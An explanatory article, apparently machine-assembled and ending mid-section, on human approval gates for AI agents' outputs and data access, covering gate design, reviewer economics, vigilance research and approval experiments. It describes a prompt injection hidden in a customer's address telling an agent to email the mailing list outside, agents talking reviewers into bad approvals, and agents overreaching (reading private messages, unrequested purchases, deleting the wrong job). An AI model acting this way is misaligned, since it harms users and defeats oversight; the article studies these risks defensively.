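# Human approval of AI-generated content and of AI access to critical data

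## What an approval gate is and why organisations add one

An approval gate is a point where an AI system's output or proposed action waits until someone approves, changes or rejects it. Organisations use two main kinds. A content gate applies before anyone publishes, sends or files AI-generated text, images or code. An access gate applies before an AI system reads, changes, deletes or shares protected data, such as medical records or a customer database. Both matter more now that companies use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, files or databases. An agent can send the text it writes, instead of leaving a person to decide what to do with it as a chatbot does.

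Suppose an electricity supplier has to tell 4,000 customers that their tariff will change in March, and an employee gives the job to an AI agent. The agent first drafts a letter from the company's templates. Nobody needs to approve this step, because the draft stays in the agent's workspace and the employee can throw it away.

To fill in the letters, the agent needs names, addresses and current tariffs, so it asks to read the customer database. At the access gate, the manager in charge of the data sees that the request covers the whole customer table, including bank details, and allows only three columns for the 4,000 affected customers. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a person or system only the access its task needs. The agent completes the letters and asks to send them. At the content gate, a reviewer in customer service opens a few, corrects a wrong date,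 checks the list of recipients and approves the letters before they go out.

Neither gate can replace the other. Suppose a customer types an instruction into the second line of their postal address, telling any AI system that reads it to email the full mailing list to an outside account. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads to divert it from its user's task. The manager did nothing wrong by letting the agent read addresses. The problem becomes visible only when the agent asks to send a message to someone who is not a customer. A reviewer who sees the message's wording but not its recipient may well approve it.

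### The parts of a gate

A working gate needs an item on hold, a reviewer with evidence to examine and real power to refuse, a link between what the reviewer approved and what the system then does, and a record. Programmers know the smallest version as the permission prompt, a message in which an AI agent asks its user to allow one particular action.

Someone has to decide which items need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where scientists run computing jobs with the help of coding agents. When the platform's approval setting is on, the agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval, but they need approval to submit any job. They also need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because an agent that could edit its own configuration without approval could change its own permissions.

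*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets out a design for business software. When an agent's action needs approval, the system saves the complete request (the tool, its settings, the records involved and a risk assessment), sends it to the approver and suspends that line of work. The agent can do other work while it waits. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the saved request unchanged; otherwise the agent receives the approver's reasons and can pass them on to its user.

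*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends showing the reviewer the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. The agent's reason deserves some suspicion. When Anthropic built an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, it deliberately hid the agent's explanations from the reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, explains that the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision by rationalising the action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. A human reviewer could be misled in the same way, so the command itself, or the list of recipients, is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

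The reviewer needs both the knowledge and the authority to decide. The customer-service reviewer in the example can judge a letter but has no authority over bank details. The system must also not treat silence as approval, because then it only notifies the reviewer. If a request goes unanswered, the handbook's options are to send another reminder, use a safe default or stop cleanly. The handbook also has a "notify" tier, which includes sending email, where the agent acts first and the user can undo the action later. That may be adequate for a note to a colleague, but not for 4,000 letters about prices, which nobody can unsend.

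Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that most systems are weakest at the link between approval and execution. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and combine their code, typically also held the login used to carry it out. Now the agent may hold the login while a person reads the change on another screen, so the change can go through without approval. Their design gives the login to a small separate program instead of the agent. Before acting, this program checks that the item's digital fingerprint matches the approved one, that the approval falls under the rules in force when the process began, and that the process passed through the required gate. If the reviewer edited the item, only the edited version may go out, and any later change cancels the approval.

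A replay of 271,035 past records of code review, translation and writing assistance showed that the scheme can work on realistic material. This test cannot establish that a company using the scheme would have fewer accidents, and the paper does not claim that it would.

Their point about records is easier to adopt. If a log records only that Alice approved something, a reader cannot tell which version she saw or which policy applied. A useful record includes the item, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's identity, the policy and the time.

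### Before, during and after

An approval gate requires a person's approval beforehand. People can also monitor a system live or audit its work later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts both as forms of oversight, along with human judgment at the design stage. In the example, live monitoring would mean an employee watching the letters go out in batches, with a stop button to hand. An audit would mean a compliance officer reading fifty of the letters in April.

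*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) classifies overseers by their influence over a decision. First-degree overseers can change the decision before it takes effect, while second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards. A reviewer at an approval gate is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor is a second-degree one. Only the reviewer can correct a wrong date before the first customer reads it, but every held item is delayed and needs a person's attention.

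*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) points out that much writing on the subject fails to separate "control" from "oversight", though one reading treats control as direct human action and oversight as broader supervision. On that reading, an approval gate is a form of control, so a policy that calls for "human oversight" does not necessarily require one.

The practice is much older than AI. A newspaper editor reads copy before it goes to press. In many banks, one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. Armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons so that nobody can use one alone. Software teams have a colleague read a change before it joins the shared code. In most of these arrangements, the second person holds something the act requires, such as a release code or a second key. The person under review also works at human speed and answers for the work, neither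 of which is guaranteed with an AI agent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe how a single request to rework a program's login code can set off dozens of permission prompts in Claude Code. The usual result is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many similar requests.

### What a gate is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and point out that without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether the human is succeeding. Approval gates usually have some mixture of five purposes, and a gate can serve one of them well while failing the rest.

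The obvious purpose of an approval gate is to catch errors. Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may overreach, taking more initiative than its user would approve of. It may misjudge how much an action affects, mistaking a shared resource for a private one. It may have been manipulated by prompt injection, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Overreach is hard to spot because it looks like competent problem-solving. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name.

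Human review can reduce errors but still leave many. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a computer system, MIDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its fully automatic findings wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong, which is still very high for fraud accusations. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the reviewers' effect.

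Stopping irreversible harm is a narrower aim. A reviewer who refuses the deletion of a live database has achieved it, even if they miss every spelling mistake. The pause for approval may itself help, since it gives somebody time to notice the danger.

Consent has little to do with accuracy. Only the person in charge of bank details may grant an agent's request to read them, even if the request contains no error and would lead to no harm. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has agreed to that goal, but not to overwriting the project's history to reach it.

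A gate also makes a named person responsible, even when that person had no real chance of catching the problem. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the notice showing which station was steering the ship was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this kind of blame scapegoating and argues that such failures often lie outside the human's control. The European Data Protection Supervisor likewise holds that adding a human does not let an organisation deflect accountability for its system.

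Finally, a law or a client may require human review. An auditor may accept a signature from a reviewer who looked at the material for two seconds, but whether that signature satisfies the law depends on the specific rule.

### How much should people approve?

Some hold that a person should approve every consequential item. *PegasusAI Studio* comes close to this in practice: it has an "autopilot" setting, but its developers have moved no class of action to it. Wang and colleagues defend approval on the grounds that whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user wants, which only the user knows. Requests are vague ("fix this bug"), they argue, and some of the missing information appears nowhere in the conversation, so even a perfect model could not recover it. They also argue that an AI model judging another model's actions can be fooled by the same hidden instructions. Of the 21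 commercial agent systems they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during the task. They acknowledge that this does not work well at present, because users become "OK-button machines", and they call for research on better ways of asking.

A second camp would reserve human review for the riskiest items. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which rules block dangerous actions, allow harmless ones and send the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. This arrangement depends on sorting actions correctly, and people in this camp disagree about how to improve the sorting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a certain kind of action, the system might stop asking. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that consistent approval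 isn't enough. They would let a rule replace the reviewer only if it states in advance which cases it covers, what its checks can miss and how to reverse a mistake. Their position is stronger, because a user who approves everything by reflex produces the same history as one who reads each request and finds it harmless.

Anthropic now argues that technical limits and automated reviewers should replace most human approval of AI systems' actions. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that approves or blocks these actions in place of a person. The technical limits include the sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent's mistakes cannot reach anything important. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In Anthropic's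 own test, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer stopped 89%. People resume reviewing after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In a conversation reported on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's Cat Wu described the main risks as "far lower than the average human reviewer".

The word "average" matters here because Anthropic is comparing its product with a busy user clicking through prompts. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The comparison doesn't describe an organisation that can give a few important items to an attentive specialist. Anthropic partly addresses the worry about hidden instructions, since its reviewer never sees the web pages and files where an attacker would plant them. It does less to address missing information about what the user wants.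 Wang and colleagues' appeal to industry practice, however, is out of date. In April 2026 they could write that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but four months later one of the systems they had counted made an automated reviewer the default on most of its plans.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that sign-off can make things worse by lending assurance to systems that nobody should deploy. He surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the overseeing that the policies assign to them. Second, because the policies depend on this oversight, they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies and vendors get a false sense of security, and front-line staff get the blame. Workload is part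 of the problem. Overseers "are on a tight schedule", Green told the Financial Times, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*.

In the electricity example, the agent might get the tariff wrong in one letter out of ten. If someone objects, the promise that a person will check every letter may persuade the company to buy the system anyway. The gate would then have done harm by helping to justify an error-prone system before it had stopped any errors. Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then let the public review that case before adoption.

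The replies to Green mostly accept his evidence but dispute what follows from it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole combination of human and machine, including the interface and the training, whereas lawmakers now tend to add a person and hope that is enough. They also note that some reasons for having a human, such as the dignity of the people affected, do not depend on accuracy. Laux agrees with Green that the remedy lies in institutions, but cautions that researchers still disagree about how much people over-trust or under-trust machines. He proposes giving overseers periodic mandates, having them decide collectively, and making their work transparent and open to challenge in court. He borrows these measures from democratic government, which has long been designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or badly motivated.

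Green was also writing about government algorithms, many of which produce predictions about strangers that an official then has to judge. A user at a permission prompt at least knows what they asked for, which should make the reviewer's task easier and somewhat weakens the first half of Green's argument as applied to AI agents. The second half still applies, because a company can cite its approval gate to justify deploying a bad agent just as readily as a government agency can cite its caseworkers.

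## How much protection a reviewer can give, by calculation

Arithmetic gives one reason to doubt, as Green does, that people can do the oversight that policies assign them. Suppose the electricity supplier now uses AI agents throughout its customer service, and they make 1,000 requests a day to send a message or change an account. Five of the requests are harmful. One, for instance, would send a customer's records to a stranger. An employee reviews all 1,000 at 30 seconds each, which takes 8.3 hours, a full working day.

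Six quantities determine whether that day is well spent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | base rate: the share of all requests that are harmful | 0.005 |
| d | detection rate: the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops | 0.15 |
| f | false rejection rate: the share of sound requests that the reviewer stops | 0.01 |
| L | average loss when a harmful request goes through | unknown |
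| D | cost of stopping a sound request | £5 |
| c | cost of reviewing one request | £0.30 |

The costs and the false rejection rate are illustrative, and c is based on a reviewer who costs £36 an hour. The detection rate is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among its paid testers.

### When a gate is worth its cost

Without a gate, each request carries an expected loss of p·L. A reviewer cuts that to p·(1−d)·L. In return, the company pays c for every review, and it pays D whenever the reviewer stops a sound request, which happens with probability (1−p)·f. The gate pays if the loss it prevents is greater than these two costs:

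p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·D

In the example, the right-hand side comes to about 35p per request and the left-hand side to 0.00075·L. The gate is therefore worth having only if a harmful request costs the company more than about £470 on average. Leaking a customer's records probably costs more than that, unlike a clumsy greeting.

If the agents improve until only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about £2,300. Better agents therefore weaken the case for reviewing every request, unless the remaining harmful requests are much more damaging. L is an average, and one deleted database can do more harm than hundreds of misdirected letters.

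The low base rate also means that most refusals are mistakes. The employee wrongly refuses only one sound request in a hundred, but that is about ten a day, compared with an average of 0.75 harmful requests stopped, so 93% of refusals are mistaken. Similarly, most positive results from a test for a rare disease can be false even if the test is quite accurate.

The inequality covers only catching errors. A gate that exists to obtain consent or comply with a law has to stay regardless of the result.

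### Spending the same hours on fewer requests

At a detection rate of 0.15, about 4.25 of the five harmful requests go through each day. Suppose instead that the company sorts requests by risk, and the employee reads only the riskiest 100, for five minutes each. This also takes 8.3 hours. If those 100 contain 90% of the harmful requests and the detection rate rises to 0.8, the employee stops 3.6 of them. About 1.4 go through, including 0.9 that the employee reads and misses and 0.5 that the employee never reads.

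The economics also improve. Harmful requests now make up 4.5% of what the employee reads, nine times the original share. Each review costs £3 instead of 30p, but the gate saves money overall if a harmful request costs more than about £85. At the same false rejection rate, the employee wrongly stops only about one request a day.

To match the old arrangement, the sorting has to do only about twice as well as chance. If the 100 selected requests contain a share s of the harmful ones, the employee stops 0.8·s of all the harm, compared with 0.15 under the old arrangement. The two are equal when s is 0.15 ÷ 0.8, or about 19%. A hundred requests picked at random would contain, on average, 10% of the harmful ones.

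Much depends on the assumption that five minutes of reading raises the detection rate from 0.15 to 0.8. A simple model gives about that figure. If every half-minute of reading uncovers 15% of the harmful requests not yet found, ten half-minutes uncover 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of offices where people review AI drafts, makes the same kind of assumption: early reading catches the easiest errors, and later reading still helps but by less and less. A reviewer should then go on reading until another minute costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The best reading time is

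t = (1/κ)·ln(κ·q·L/w)

where q is the risk that this particular request is harmful, w is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and κ is the rate at which reading uncovers harm. If κ·q·L is less than w, even the first minute isn't worth it. With a loss of £1,000 per harmful request, the example gives nearly ten minutes for each of the selected 100 and no time at all for the other 900. The company would need two reviewers for that. *Queue & AI* adds that w is more than a wage, because every minute spent on one item keeps the rest of the queue waiting.

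*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar model on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written drafts containing seeded errors (known errors inserted to measure whether reviewers catch them). The reviewers caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When left to decide how much to check, they checked either nothing or everything in almost every review. When they knew that only 2% of drafts were faulty, they checked nothing in three out of four reviews, which roughly fitted the costs stated in their instructions. People may behave differently, but the result is a reminder that a reviewer can skip checks because the expected benefit is too small, rather than out of laziness.

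Several other assumptions could fail:

- Extra minutes help only if the evidence, such as a message's recipient, is on the screen.
- The example treats the sorting as free and all harmful requests as equally costly. If the sorting misses precisely the worst ones, the count of 1.4 is too comforting.
- An attacker who learns the sorting rules can write a prompt injection that produces a request in the unread 900.
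- People may disagree about what is harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions by risk and found only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detection rate then depends partly on whose labels count as correct.

Too many requests can defeat this arrangement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. If the supplier goes back to reviewing everything and its agents make 2,000 requests a day, one employee has 15 seconds for each. In the simple model above, the detection rate then falls to about 8%, and nine of the ten harmful requests go through. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search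 less and grant more patents, and those patents are, on average, less likely to be valid.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 995 of 1,000 requests, or 99.5%. A reviewer who refuses five requests a day at random would have the same approval rate but would stop a harmful request only about once every forty days. The employee who spends 30 seconds on each request approves 98.9%, and so looks stricter than the perfect reviewer but misses 85% of the harm.

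The approval rate equals 1 − p·d − (1−p)·f. When p is 0.005, replacing a reviewer who catches nothing with one who catches everything changes the rate by only half a percentage point. A small change in the false rejection rate can hide this difference. For the same reason, the approval rates that companies log may not show how much their reviewers catch.

A high approval rate does show that a reviewer gives little protection if other evidence shows that many requests are harmful. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of requests were harmful, and the reviewer approved 99.9% of all requests. The reviewer refused only one request in a thousand, and so stopped at most 2% of the harmful ones. Without such an audit, a company that wants to know d has to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

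### Adding a second reviewer

The supplier might ask two people to read each of the selected 100 requests and stop any request that either of them refuses. If their misses are independent, both miss a harmful request with probability (1−d)², which is 4% when d is 0.8. If they tend to miss the same ones, the probability is higher:

(1−d)² + ρ·d·(1−d)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when both always miss the same requests. With ρ at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 12%. The number of harmful requests going through each day falls from 1.4 to about 1.0, compared with 0.7 if the reviewers were independent, and the company pays for twice the hours in both cases.

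In practice, ρ depends on why people miss things. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, had people look for a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice, in random order. In one condition, people missed 41% of the Ts the first time and 36% the second. They missed 20% both times, compared with the 15% expected if the misses had been independent. Across the experiments, the measure of overlap, which equals ρ when the two miss rates are the same, averaged between 0.11 and 0.30. That is encouraging for double review, but the test compared two attempts by the same person, not two people, and used letters on a screen.

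The overlap seems to come from hard items. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, repeated the method with 22 people and made some of the Ts faint. When a display contained two clear Ts, people missed a T on both showings 4.8% of the time, about what chance predicts. When one was faint, this rose to 17.8%, mostly because people missed the same T again. This is a problem for approval gates, since prompt injections are designed to be hard to see. Two reviewers looking at the same incomplete screen would do even worse, with a ρ close to 1 for whatever the screen leaves out.

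Using an AI system as one of the two readers doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, and the AI had also missed 32 (71%) of them. No usable system misses 71% of all cancers, so the overlap was almost certainly well above chance. The AI had correctly marked the other 13, but the radiologists dismissed the marks.

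A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful, an effect psychologists call social loafing. If each reviewer counts on the other and their individual detection rates fall from 0.8 to 0.6, then with ρ at 0.5 they jointly miss 28% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for one attentive reviewer.

### Why the detection rate falls in use

The calculations so far use a fixed detection rate. In practice, the rate tends to fall once a reviewer settles into the job. Psychologists studied the reasons for this in radar rooms, hospitals and chemical plants long before AI agents existed.

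The oldest finding, on vigilance, comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force asked to study why radar operators missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional irregular jumps. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge concluded from such research that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

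Mackworth's result applies most directly to live monitoring, because his signal was gone in a moment, while a request at an approval gate stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also notes that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to office work.

The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is closer to the reviewer's situation because it appears even when people can look for as long as they like. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and two colleagues, modelled on baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the displays and 30% when they appeared in one display in a hundred.

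Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, so those seven were visible on the mammograms.

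The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists knew that the second session was a test, and most of those who read cases in the clinic did not take part in the test. The researchers argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That's reasonable, but people also tend to try harder when they know they are being tested.

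Researchers have some disagreement about what causes the effect, and the cause matters for gates. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They asked 20 people to search for tools among other objects. Without a way to correct mistakes, people missed 10% of tools when half the displays had one and 31% when only 2% did. People who could take back their last answer missed 4% and 10% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

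If reviewers miss things because they habitually answer too fast, an undo button and a short delay before the agent acts would recover many of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff thought this habit was unlikely to affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, but Evans and colleagues later found a large effect among radiologists. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to wandering attention after an experiment with 60 people. An undo button is little use to a reviewer whose attention had wandered. Both causes probably contribute, with habit mattering more at a permission prompt that takes two seconds to answer and wandering attention in a long queue of documents.

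Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to cure the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, and it also produced more false alarms.

That side effect suggests that rarity affects both how well people see and how willing they are to raise an alarm. *Beyond detection rate* makes this argument about vigilance, where a falling detection rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is noticing less or has grown reluctant to object. In the formula, d and f often move together. False alarms in the hospital were also somewhat less frequent when cancers were rare (20% against 27%), although this difference could have been chance.

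In the worked example, sorting raises the share of harmful requests that the employee sees from 0.5% to 4.5%, which should make them easier to catch. But harmful requests may be of many kinds, each much rarer than the total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. So an employee who stops wrong tariffs every day may still miss an attempt to export the customer table if it happens only once a year.

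Reviewers also come to trust a machine that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people neglect to monitor a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as when a developer gets a permission prompt while writing code. The review found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Telling the supplier's employee to read more carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

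Repetition also causes habituation, in which people respond less and less to a warning that keeps appearing without consequence. An employee who reviews every request sees 199 sound ones for each harmful one, all in the same window with the same two buttons. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with every request, and finds that safety is greatest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. Sending more than that reduces safety, because each additional request causes more harm by wearing down the reviewer's attention than its review prevents. The best number to send depends on how fast real reviewers tire, which a company would have to measure for itself.

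Bainbridge's paper, written about chemical plants and aircraft, explains why better automation can make all this worse. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine decides faster and uses more information, the person can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An approval gate eases the time pressure because the request waits, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent idea of the right answer.

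That knowledge fades without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The supplier's first reviewers probably spent years writing to customers about tariffs, but their successors may only have approved letters that an agent wrote. Making them sign for each letter would not fix this. Bainbridge noted that plants used to make operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested regular practice instead, either on the real process or on a simulator, and thought that the most reliable systems might need to spend the most on it, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

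## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an AI agent's actions

The electricity supplier's calculations depend heavily on the detection rate, which has to come from experiments. In a typical experiment, an AI agent proposes a series of actions, some of them harmful or unwanted, and researchers count how many of the harmful or unwanted ones reviewers refuse. In results published in 2026, reviewers refused from about one in seven to three in four of them.

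### One dangerous command among many routine ones

The lowest of these figures comes from the largest controlled experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, in which they answered an agent's permission prompts as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to the prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

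Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands, so the results they would have achieved together can be calculated. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

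| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A gate that stopped a command whenever either the testers or the automated reviewer objected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. This detection rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the automated reviewer's alone and 76 points higher than the testers' alone.

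The testers also refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer wrongly allowed. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. They probably refused fewer because some commands were hard for both to judge. These figures are for a setup in which a person still reads every prompt. Someone who saw only the few commands that the automated reviewer flagged as doubtful might do better.

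Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. That fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Some of the drop may be because the people who click through prompts fastest also reach the fiftieth prompt soonest.

The test has other weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer with years of work on the machine has more reason to read the prompt, but also has more to think about. Anthropic doesn't report how many routine commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused in this experiment. Those figures matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

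Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The announcement that reported the experiment advertises that business customers who use the automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. An independent repetition would be very useful. Still, only a very large bias in the design could explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of answering prompts, they might do better to set permissions once, before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

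Each participant supervised an AI assistant that took 18 actions over a simulated day. The assistant was supposed to sort out the user's inbox and calendar, get the user to the airport and finish the trip plans. Eleven actions served those goals. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting, or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

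One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group began by setting a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

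People who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6%. After Yan adjusted for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writers also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

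Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision until a permission prompt appeared. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to permission prompts. They approved 133 of those 199 (67%), whereas the people who had to answer a prompt for every action approved 40%.

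The rule-writers blocked less of the overreach than the first group because they approved a larger share of their prompts. If they had approved prompts at the first group's 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost exactly what the first group blocked. The "ask" rules therefore explain why writing rules gave no extra protection, but they don't account for the gap between the groups.

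People who chose "never" got no prompt, so those who did get one were probably more permissive to begin with, which accounts for some of that readiness. But the 39.6% counts everybody, including the people with "never" rules, so this selection can't explain the overall result. Yan's data don't show what does. Perhaps people who have written "ask me first" feel they have already taken a precaution, but that is a guess.

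Rules could have helped most with private information. Both actions that read private data were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the user needed. A "never" rule for spending, by contrast, would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. For private information, 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 let the assistant read the user's private messages. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because nobody yet knew what the assistant would try.

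People also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about what such an assistant should do without being asked. The rule-writers later got 56 prompts for kinds of overreach they had said should never happen, and approved 24. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since the study took only about 11 minutes. They may have changed their minds once they saw a specific request with a small price and a helpful purpose.

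In the automated-review group, the model referred ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, which is close to the best sorting can do. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts these people saw, compared with 39% for those who answered every prompt. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Sorting helps in the electricity example because a reviewer with fewer requests notices more, but it helps much less when a reviewer reads and understands a request and still approves it.

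Yan defined overreach as going beyond what the user had originally asked for, so it can include actions the user would welcome. In the group that answered every prompt, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would be glad of. If a gate exists to obtain consent, a person who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and agrees has given it, so approving overreach is not necessarily a failure of the gate. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach. It is more worrying that 35% of the group let the assistant read private messages.

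The money and the messages were imaginary, so people had little reason to guard them. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, to even out the groups. Among the people recruited earlier, the gap was slightly larger (25 points), but only 16 of them were rule-writers.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but saved little time. People who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt. That difference could be due to chance. All three groups felt similarly in control, so asking users whether they felt in control would not have revealed which design protected them least.

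### When every step looks permitted

Yan's prompts described each action fully, so a careful reader could see what would happen. But some harm can't be seen from the action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".

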